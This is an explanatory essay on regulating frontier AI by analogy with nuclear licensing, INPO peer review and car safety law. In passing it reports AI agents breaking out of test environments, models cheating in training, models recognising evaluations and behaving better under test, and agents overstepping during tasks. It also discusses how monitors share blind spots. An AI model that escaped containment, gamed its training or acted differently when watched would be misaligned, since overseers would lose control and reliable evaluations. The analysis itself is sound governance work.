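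OpenAI adopted the approach after its agents' break-ins. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.) Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

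The guidelines cover only training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards, penalties for models that cheat in their training environments, and limits on training if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company calls its overlapping safeguards "defense in depth", and it has also cut its training clusters off from the live internet.

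The weak part is that the people who judge the argument all work for OpenAI. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, that any of them could veto a training run, and that the managers responsible for the run would answer for it in their performance reviews. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but the process has no equivalent of an NRC reviewer, whose career doesn't depend on the product under review. Anthropic publishes risk reports for a similar purpose every three to six months, but thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company promises only to "work towards" outside review of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that both governments and developers would need more capacity to review such documents properly.

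Even so, a partial safety case is better than none. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but judges that following them in full would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. Writing down why a training run is safe at least gives a regulator or court something to check later.

### Did licensing make reactors too expensive?

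American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and utilities cancelled more than 100 of them. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, calculated in 1981 that the cost of building a reactor had risen by 142% after inflation between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. He attributed most of the difference to stricter safety standards. The physicist Bernard Cohen later argued that constantly changing rules had quadrupled costs. Regulators often added requirements when a plant was half built, so workers had to tear out pipes and cables while the company paid interest on its loans.

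More recent work attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues at MIT traced roughly 30% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements and more than half to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers and on-site engineering. They also found that plants got more expensive when companies repeated a design, and that workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some soft costs, such as supervising inspections, result from regulation, so its true share is uncertain. But high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand would have hurt the industry under any rules.

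Vogtle supports the later view. Its new reactors had their licences by 2012, yet they came into service about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. The delays came mainly from unfinished designs, badly made parts and a contractor's bankruptcy. Critics of the NRC reply, correctly, that the builders needed approval each time they departed from the licensed design, but this doesn't explain most of the overrun.

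The best argument against strict licensing is that people used deadlier power sources, such as coal, instead of nuclear power. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A regulator that refuses a reactor isn't held responsible for the coal plant that replaces it. An AI licensing agency would have the same bias toward refusal, because people would blame it for a disaster but not for delaying a medicine by two years.

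A utility whose plant is delayed by five years pays interest on it while it earns nothing, but an AI developer could keep selling its older models during a 90-day delay. The developer could lose its lead in that time, though the loss would be smaller if the rule applied to all its domestic competitors.

### Weaker rules to power data centres

Defenders of nuclear licensing can point out that no member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. They now worry that AI is helping to dismantle the licensing system. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, AI companies hope to draw 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so conventional plants can't meet that demand, however fast the NRC approves them.

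The government has changed the rules anyway. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their major regulations to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects in particular that the NRC must consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits, because both have reasons to speed up AI and neither has the relevant experience. The Department of Energy has also picked ten companies for test reactors that it will authorise itself, without an NRC licence, so it both promotes and regulates these reactors, as the AEC once did.

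The radiation limits are based on a model in which any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Guerra and Khlaaf oppose dropping this model without a well-tested replacement. Critics of the model are right that the evidence at very low doses is weak, but that doesn't show those doses are harmless. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that hurrying is itself dangerous.

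Faster reviews needn't be weaker, though. In December 2025, NRC staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

Guerra and Khlaaf also criticize the use of language models to write licensing documents. They argue that engineers come to understand a plant by working through its safety argument, and that they would skip this work if a model generated the document. The same objection applies to an AI company that lets its own models draft its safety cases.

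### Estimating how often a model will fail

Physics largely explains how reactors fail. Engineers know how hot the fuel gets without cooling and how much pressure the concrete can bear, and they have decades of data on pumps and valves. A frontier AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so engineers cannot build a fault tree for it, and there is not yet an accepted method for estimating the probability that it will do something catastrophic.

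Testing can't easily fill the gap. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a dangerous action, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of such actions is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a dangerous action. Even at one in a million, a model that handled a billion tasks a day could take a thousand dangerous actions a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

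Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the chance that all of them fail only if they fail independently. When a developer uses one model to monitor another that it trained in a similar way, both may have the same blind spot, much as one flood can disable two generators. Unlike a flood, an AI system can also search for weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI's agents searched for a way out of their test environment until they found one.

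Licensing can work without good estimates of accident probabilities. The AEC licensed power reactors for nearly two decades before WASH-1400, relying on strong containment, wide safety margins and sites away from cities. An AI agency could likewise require barriers such as isolated training clusters and tight limits on what an agent may do without human approval. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. He was writing about international controls, but frontier training currently fits this description well enough for domestic licensing too, and with so few developers, the agency would have few applications to review.

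The barriers would need constant revision. Engineers can calculate in advance the pressure a containment building has to withstand, and the reactor inside won't become more powerful without a new application, but nobody can calculate what the next AI model will be able to break out of. An agency would therefore have to review each major training run, and much faster than the NRC reviews reactors. OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra within a month of releasing it, whereas an 18-month review is considered quick for a reactor.

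## Nuclear operators inspecting one another after Three Mile Island

American reactors also have inspectors from their own industry. In December 1979 the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends engineers from one company to examine another company's plant. INPO has no legal powers and doesn't publish its findings. Even so, it is probably the most admired case of self-regulation in a dangerous industry. In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy, proposed that AI companies build something like it.

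### A stuck valve in Pennsylvania

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve in the cooling system opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they turned down the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and most studies have found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby.

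The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The NRC kept similar reactors by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, out of service until their owners had made changes. It stopped issuing operating licences for months and ordered new equipment and procedures at every plant in the country. Victor, writing in the Los Angeles Times, recalls that *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a meltdown, had opened 12 days before the accident. Utilities learned that bad performance by one of them could destroy public confidence in them all.

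A warning from another plant might have prevented the accident. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, also built by Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% power and that someone noticed the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to alert its customers, but no alert reached Three Mile Island before the accident. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, wanted the industry to set its own standards, evaluate plants independently and study operating experience systematically. The utilities had already started planning the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when the commission reported.

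### Confidential grades and an insurer

About every two years, an INPO team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some are permanent INPO staff, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other operators. They watch crews in the control room and on the simulator, follow repair jobs, question employees, and compare what they see with INPO's written criteria, which go beyond the legal requirements. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and the company has to explain how it will fix each problem. The engineers on loan also take good ideas back to their own companies.

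INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5, and shows the grades to rival chief executives but never to the public. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who interviewed INPO officials and utility executives for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described an annual private meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each plant's name and grade. An executive whose plant had a bad grade had to sit among colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. If embarrassment didn't work, INPO could complain to his company's directors.

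Training has a separate review. Every few years, a board that includes members from outside the industry uses INPO's inspection to decide whether to accredit a plant's courses for operators and technicians. Since 1993 the NRC has accepted this accreditation as a way of meeting its own training rule, so losing it would cause legal trouble as well as embarrassment.

Utilities can also face a financial penalty through their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long outages. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would have to find other property insurance, which the NRC requires it to carry.

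INPO still needed the regulator when a company refused to listen. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for several years with little result. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, INPO told the owning company's board that its plans didn't deal with the failures of its senior managers, and the president and the chairman soon left. INPO's advice had much more force once the company was paying for a reactor it couldn't run.

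INPO's inspections are confidential because managers are more willing to admit mistakes to peers if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. So people who live near a reactor can read the NRC's own inspection reports but can't find out how the industry grades the reactor.

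### What the figures can show

The safety record improved greatly after 1979. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, or "scrams", a year. Scrams stress equipment and usually mean that something has broken or someone has made a mistake. By the early 1990s the typical reactor had about one a year, and since about 2000 the median plant has usually had none.

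Output rose too. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible electricity in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and they have produced more than 90% in most recent years. The improvement in the 1990s alone added as much electricity as about 25 extra reactors would have. Victor credits INPO with making the industry both safer and more profitable, and the figures are at least consistent with this.

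It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no similar group of non-member plants for comparison. During the same years, the NRC imposed post-accident rules on every plant, stationed resident inspectors at the plants and published its own grades until the late 1990s. Operators also fixed early faults at young plants, and some of the worst performers closed permanently, which raised the industry average.

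Market reform came later and reached only some plants, so economists have been able to measure it better. From 1999 many utilities sold their reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity at market prices. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared these reactors with the ones that remained under traditional price regulation, in a 2012 study, and found that deregulation and consolidation went with an increase of about 10% in operating performance, mostly because the reactors spent less time out of service. That is a large effect, but the national average had already climbed most of the way by 2000, when the sales had barely begun. (Some managers may have been preparing for competition before it arrived.)

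Rees's interviews are the best evidence that INPO itself changed how people worked. They show how peer pressure reached a particular control room, which national averages cannot show. But he relied heavily on industry insiders, who had reason to say that the industry had reformed itself. Peach Bottom, his most vivid case, suggests that INPO achieved things with the NRC that it had failed to achieve alone.

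### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found the hole that acid had eaten into the reactor's lid. The hole was about six inches deep, and the lining beneath it, roughly a centimetre thick, had been holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, with obvious signs. Rust-coloured deposits had streamed from the lid during a refuelling stop in 2000. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged every day or two instead of lasting for weeks, and staff repeatedly had to clean acid deposits off the air coolers. On INPO's usual schedule, its teams would have visited at least twice during this period. Whatever they reported, the company didn't clean the lid and look underneath. The NRC's resident inspectors were there the whole time and also missed the corrosion.

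This was a bad failure for a system built to spread warnings, since the NRC had told operators to guard against this kind of corrosion in 1988. It also shows that two sets of inspectors aren't always independent checks, since both had come to see Davis-Besse as a well-run plant and focused too much on its good output. After the discovery, INPO wrote new guidance on safety culture and looked harder for managers who put production first. The government punished the plant's owner, which paid more than $33 million in fines and penalties, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

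No American reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, as INPO's defenders can point out, but INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Davis-Besse came close to a meltdown, and a thin layer of stainless steel helped prevent it.

### Victor's case for copying it

Victor sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institute well and has some reason to favor it. He argues that regulation involves two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid the worst of them. The second is to impose binding rules and punish violations. INPO does only the first, which he thinks is also what AI executives mean when they ask for "regulation" or a slowdown.

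He wants the big AI companies to set up a consortium for peer review. He thinks nuclear self-regulation worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that a review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. A handful of companies control most of the frontier market, so a small group working inside the United States could start the consortium and then expand it. He wants them to start soon because new developers will make agreement harder.

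Victor acknowledges that few AI companies would lend out key employees or let their trade secrets leave the company. He proposes hiring engineers who worry about keeping AI under control, instead of borrowing them, and paying them well enough to stay. That may work, but INPO's borrowed engineers are good reviewers partly because they were running a reactor the week before. Full-time inspectors would have to work hard to keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

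He also concedes that companies in other industries regulate themselves mostly because they fear disaster and stricter government rules, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. He concludes that AI companies must therefore build the system themselves. But Peach Bottom is evidence that learning from inspections depends on the power to punish, because operators can ignore the visiting experts' advice if nobody can close their plant.

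### The Accord, the Forum and the embedded evaluators

Six companies have promised something that looks a little like INPO. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
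2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) notes that each lab picks its own auditor, an arrangement that has worked poorly in clothing factories.

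Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on safety testing, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. INPO also shares information among its members, which might have passed a warning from Ohio to Pennsylvania before the Three Mile Island accident. Unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't carry out inspections.

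Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two weeks before the Accord, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will give these evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors more than INPO's visiting teams, but a resident inspector can call on the NRC, which has the power to shut the plant. Victor thinks the evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but without the independence the job needs.

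| | INPO | White House Accord | Frontier Model Forum | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | An internal team and an outside auditor | Nobody | Outside experts inside the company |
| Who picks them | INPO | The company | Not applicable | The company |
| Grade | 1 to 5, known to other chief executives | None; reports go to a board committee | None | None announced |
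| Pressure on a bad performer | Peers, premiums, the NRC | The company's own board | Peers | The company's own promise |
| Members | Every US operator | Six companies | Large developers that choose to join | Anthropic and OpenAI |

The biggest gap is in the third row. A chief executive who signs the Accord never has to explain a bad audit to the other five. The board committee is sensible because its members can overrule a manager who is in a hurry, but directors answer to the same shareholders who want the product released.

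For now, the Accord doesn't go much further than the leading labs' existing pledges, according to the Center for AI Safety. The center suggests that the regular meetings may matter most, if they let companies discuss safety without breaking competition law. An outside auditor and a board committee would be a bigger change for a company with weaker safety practices.

### What has happened since October

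The companies took two months to agree on dates. On 3 December they met members of the government's task force, and the White House then published a timetable, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for a board committee to have met to review compliance.

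The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on how to audit internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They are due to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, which is awkward. INPO also began evaluating plants before it had finished its criteria, but it wrote the criteria itself and applied them to everyone.

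Clayton, who runs the Super Intelligence Force, has talked about a tougher role for government. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. His example was Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The task force has until the start of February, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the first announcements that gave the task force a part in enforcing the Accord, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

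Three of the signatories are planning a more ambitious body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support in the administration.

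The most detailed account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. Its planners are still debating whether it should test models itself. Certified auditors would fix one of the Accord's weaknesses. But Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, whereas INPO covered every American operator from the beginning, including those that most needed it.

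### Two readings of the nuclear record

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks letting AI companies police themselves would be a clear mistake. She points to Meta, which began self-governance initiatives around 2018. They seemed meant to keep the government away, she writes, and jury trials have since revealed that Meta was hiding evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She wants prosecutors to use existing laws on negligence, defective products and deception, and Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

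Lina Khan also cites nuclear energy, but as a success for government regulation. Her account and Victor's are both incomplete, since INPO's inspectors worked at plants that the NRC could close. Her point about hidden evidence is harder for Victor to answer. INPO's confidentiality was tolerable because the NRC had its own people on site and published what they found. If an AI consortium kept its grades secret, the public would have to trust it without independent published findings.

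An article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, takes the other side. Written before the Accord, it argues that nobody in government can work out how to regulate AI and that the companies causing the disruption will have to do it. It relies on a paper by Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, who writes that laws move slowly, coalitions break up, and technical definitions go out of date. Gavoor also thinks self-regulation can be economically rational, because a regime that works reduces the threat of outside regulation.

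Gavoor is right about definitions, since any compute threshold becomes less useful over time. His account of why companies would regulate themselves is less reassuring. Companies that do so to avoid something worse must believe that something worse is coming, and he himself observes that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies that would impose it. City Journal's preferred model, a digital version of FINRA, isn't purely private either, because Congress would grant it enforcement powers.

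City Journal's history is also somewhat selective. It cites the 50 years between the Wright brothers and the law that created the Federal Aviation Administration as evidence that regulation usually arrives late, but the federal government had been licensing pilots and certifying aircraft since the 1920s. In nuclear power, the licensing law came before the first commercial reactor.

### Rivals who share a reputation

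The most serious difference from 1979 is that AI has no dependable regulator, though some government bodies could partly fill the role. Londono argues that the FTC could act against a lab that breaks its public promises under the Accord, since misleading consumers is illegal. This is a real possibility, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is on the task force. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to get an order and then catch the company breaking it. A promise that a company "will aim" to hold a meeting would also be hard to prove false.

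California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that Newsom had already signed laws creating a framework for independent verification bodies and a registry of AI auditors. A state that could order a shutdown would give a private inspector much of the backing that INPO gets from the NRC. The recommendations aren't law yet, and Congress might override them.

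The federal government can hurt an AI company when it wants to, as Anthropic found in June when export controls took its newest models offline. But such an unpredictable power doesn't support self-regulation very well. INPO could warn a utility in advance because the utility knew roughly what the NRC would do about sleeping operators, whereas nobody can usefully warn an AI company about a standard that officials haven't written down.

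Technical differences between AI labs are less of an obstacle to peer inspection than people might expect. American utilities bought their reactors from four manufacturers, and an engineer who ran one pressurised-water reactor could judge another. Frontier labs train broadly similar models by similar methods, so a researcher from one would understand the work at another. But an AI company could lose its lead if a visitor copied a training technique, whereas a utility had nothing to lose if its neighbour copied a maintenance routine. Reviewers could reduce this risk by looking only at containment, access controls and incident records, where there are fewer secrets. Most of the failures in the summer of 2026 were in these areas.

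Competition makes this worse. In 1979 a utility had a local monopoly, so it couldn't lose customers to a plant in the next state. INPO did survive the arrival of electricity markets 20 years later. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety didn't get worse at the reactors utilities had sold, and may have improved on some measures. So a system like INPO's doesn't seem to need monopolies to keep going, though it may have needed them to start. Electricity is also the same product whoever makes it, whereas AI companies compete on the abilities that make their models dangerous.

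After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling, while noting that oil companies compete and guard their techniques. The commission warned the companies not to run the new safety body through the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group, but they did so the next year.

AI companies only partly share a reputation. A disaster at one would probably lead to rules for all of them, and public anger about the Hugging Face break-in extended beyond OpenAI. But a smaller failure can help a rival, since a worried customer can switch labs within days, and Anthropic in particular sells itself as the careful company. Victor doubts that any AI escape so far has been bad enough to prompt serious self-regulation.

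The utilities also found that inspecting only one another was not enough. INPO could do nothing about Soviet reactors, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 damaged public support for nuclear power in countries that had never built a reactor of that design. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with peer reviews based on INPO's. An American AI consortium would have the same problem with Chinese companies, which already release powerful models that anyone can download.

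## Car safety law: standards, recalls and crash tests

Reactors in the United States need a licence, but carmakers certify their own new cars there, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them after they go on sale. In Europe, a carmaker has to wait for official approval before selling a new car. Someone who wants AI regulated like cars, as Amodei does, could therefore mean either system, but only the European one would require a new AI model to be approved before release.

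### Blaming the driver

For the first half of the twentieth century, American officials and carmakers mostly blamed crashes on drivers. They taught road safety in schools, fined speeders and straightened dangerous bends, but paid little attention to how the inside of a car injured people in a collision. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a young man, was one of a few researchers who studied this. He started a project at Cornell University that collected reports of crash injuries. It found that people often died because a door flew open or because they hit a rigid steering column, and engineers could fix both problems without changing how people drove.

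Carmakers did little of this voluntarily. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards as optional extras and advertised them heavily. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell, although many of Ford's customers had paid for the padding. Front seat belts became standard equipment only around 1964, after several states passed laws requiring them.

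In November 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of knowing how to protect people and spending the money on styling instead. His first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear wheels could tuck under the car in a sharp turn. General Motors helped to make him famous by hiring detectives to look into his private life, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to him at a Senate hearing. (Government tests later found that the Corvair handled no worse than similar cars, so Nader's best-known example was one of his weaker ones.)

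Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in the summer of 1966 with no votes against it, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September. The act gave a federal agency, which became NHTSA in 1970, the power to set standards for car design. The first standards took effect in 1968.

### Standards, labels and recalls

The Act tells NHTSA to write standards for how a car performs. In its *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026), NHTSA describes the aim as setting performance targets "without locking in particular technological pathways". In one test, a car hits a solid barrier at up to 35 mph with dummies in the front seats. Instruments in each dummy's head record the acceleration, and engineers work out a head injury criterion (HIC):

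HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

The duration is in seconds and the acceleration is in g, multiples of the force of gravity. Engineers choose the stretch of the crash, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest result. For a dummy the size of an average man, the limit is 700. A head that slows at a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds scores 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418, and passes. At 80 g the score is about 859, and the car fails. The maker can get the number down with a softer steering wheel, a longer bonnet that crumples, or a better airbag. (Congress has sometimes prescribed the device anyway, as it did with airbags in 1991.)

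The maker then certifies its own cars. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the maker attaches a label to each vehicle declaring that it complies, and needs no government approval to sell it. NHTSA buys some cars from ordinary dealers and tests them, so the maker can't pick out cars that are likely to do well.

A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous fault, which is why the Act also covers defects. The process usually goes like this:

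1. Owners complain to NHTSA, and makers report injuries, warranty claims and recalls abroad.
2. NHTSA's investigators look for a pattern, first in a preliminary evaluation and then in a longer engineering analysis.
3. If they find a safety defect, they ask for a recall. Most makers agree, but NHTSA can order one, and the maker can fight the order in court.
4. The maker writes to the owners and repairs the cars free of charge.

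A manufacturer that discovers a defect itself must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also report foreign recalls, a requirement Congress added in 2000 after learning that Ford had replaced Firestone tyres in other countries before doing so in the United States.

The system depends on carmakers reporting honestly and on officials noticing patterns. Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew for about a decade that an ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA staff suggested an investigation in 2007, but the agency decided against it. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The largest fine NHTSA could impose at the time was $35 million, a small sum for a company of GM's size.

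Crash-test ratings put pressure on carmakers through buyers rather than the law. In the late 1970s NHTSA began crashing cars at 35 mph, when the standard required only 30, and publishing the results. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the cars had to absorb about 36% more energy. In 1995 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started its own tests to encourage carmakers to exceed the federal minimum. Carmakers don't have to do well in these tests, but reviews of a car mention its bad ratings.

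### Approval before sale

Under European type approval, by contrast, an authority must certify a new design before sales can begin. The maker applies to the approval authority of an EU country, a designated laboratory tests the design, and the authority issues a certificate that is valid in every member state. The maker also has to show that cars from the production line match the approved design.

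| | American safety rules | European type approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker certifies its own cars | An authority approves the design |
| Who tests | The maker, then NHTSA on cars it buys | A laboratory that the authority has designated |
| After sale | Defect investigations and recalls | Production checks, market surveillance and recalls |
| The same rule for AI | The developer declares that its model meets a standard and releases it | The developer waits for a certificate |

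The United States uses both systems on the same car. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, a maker can't sell a new vehicle until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified its emissions. A country can therefore choose a system for each kind of risk. For example, it could require advance approval for the risk that an AI model helps someone make biological weapons, and let developers certify everything else. The European Union approves cars in advance but not AI models.

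The EU has about 45 road deaths per million people a year and the United States about 115, but this is weak evidence for type approval, because Americans drive much further and Europe has stricter speed limits and drink-driving laws. Type approval also has a weakness, since the maker can choose which country's authority to apply to and pays for the tests.

### Designing for the test

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on emissions tests. About 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide had software that checked for signs of a laboratory test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the road wheels turned. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

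The EPA had certified the American cars before sale, and European authorities had approved theirs. Neither detected the software, because it could recognise their published test procedure. Approval in advance therefore worked no better here than self-certification would have. Outside researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting the cars with portable instruments and measuring them in normal driving.

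Carmakers can also design for a test without breaking any law. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Many cars did badly, and makers strengthened them. Four years later IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one did as well on the passenger's side, and some makers had reinforced only the driver's side.

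An AI developer could deliberately cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did, but a model might also behave better during tests without anyone having told it to, and without the developer knowing. Models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, as OpenAI acknowledges in its training guidelines.

In May 2026 Common Sense Media, a charity that rates films and apps for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to do what its backers call independent crash testing for AI. According to *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* (Duffy, 2026), the institute will try to provoke harmful answers from products that young people use, publish the results as guides for parents, and set benchmarks for developers. Its initial budget is $20 million a year, some of it from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic. The institute says its funders will have no say in the research. But IIHS is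 funded by insurers, who save money when cars get safer, while two of the institute's funders have ties to the products it will test.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests can't work for AI the way they do for cars. A car that protects its occupants at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand how speed and structure affect a collision. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request affect a model's answer. To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote 20 versions of each, changing the format and small details such as capital letters but keeping the harmful content. They gave all the versions to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for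 one it varied by about 20.

Their models were small, open and well behind the frontier, and some of the variation must come from chance and the automated judge. But evaluators of frontier models have the same worry. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside the tested settings.

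Stanovsky and colleagues make the crash test sound more reliable than it is. The SUVs passed on one side and did worse on the other, and buyers got no warning of this from any theory of collisions. IIHS responded by adding a test, and it has kept adding tests for 30 years. AI evaluators can also add tests, and they can vary their questions so that developers can't prepare for them. They will have many more cases to cover, though, because a car can hit things in only a limited number of ways.

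### A wooden wheel in New York

Courts can also hold carmakers liable for defects. In 1910 Donald MacPherson, a stonecutter in New York State, was injured in a crash when a wheel on his Buick collapsed because its wooden spokes were defective. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and hadn't inspected it properly. At the time, a person could usually sue a manufacturer for negligence only if the two had a contract, and MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer.

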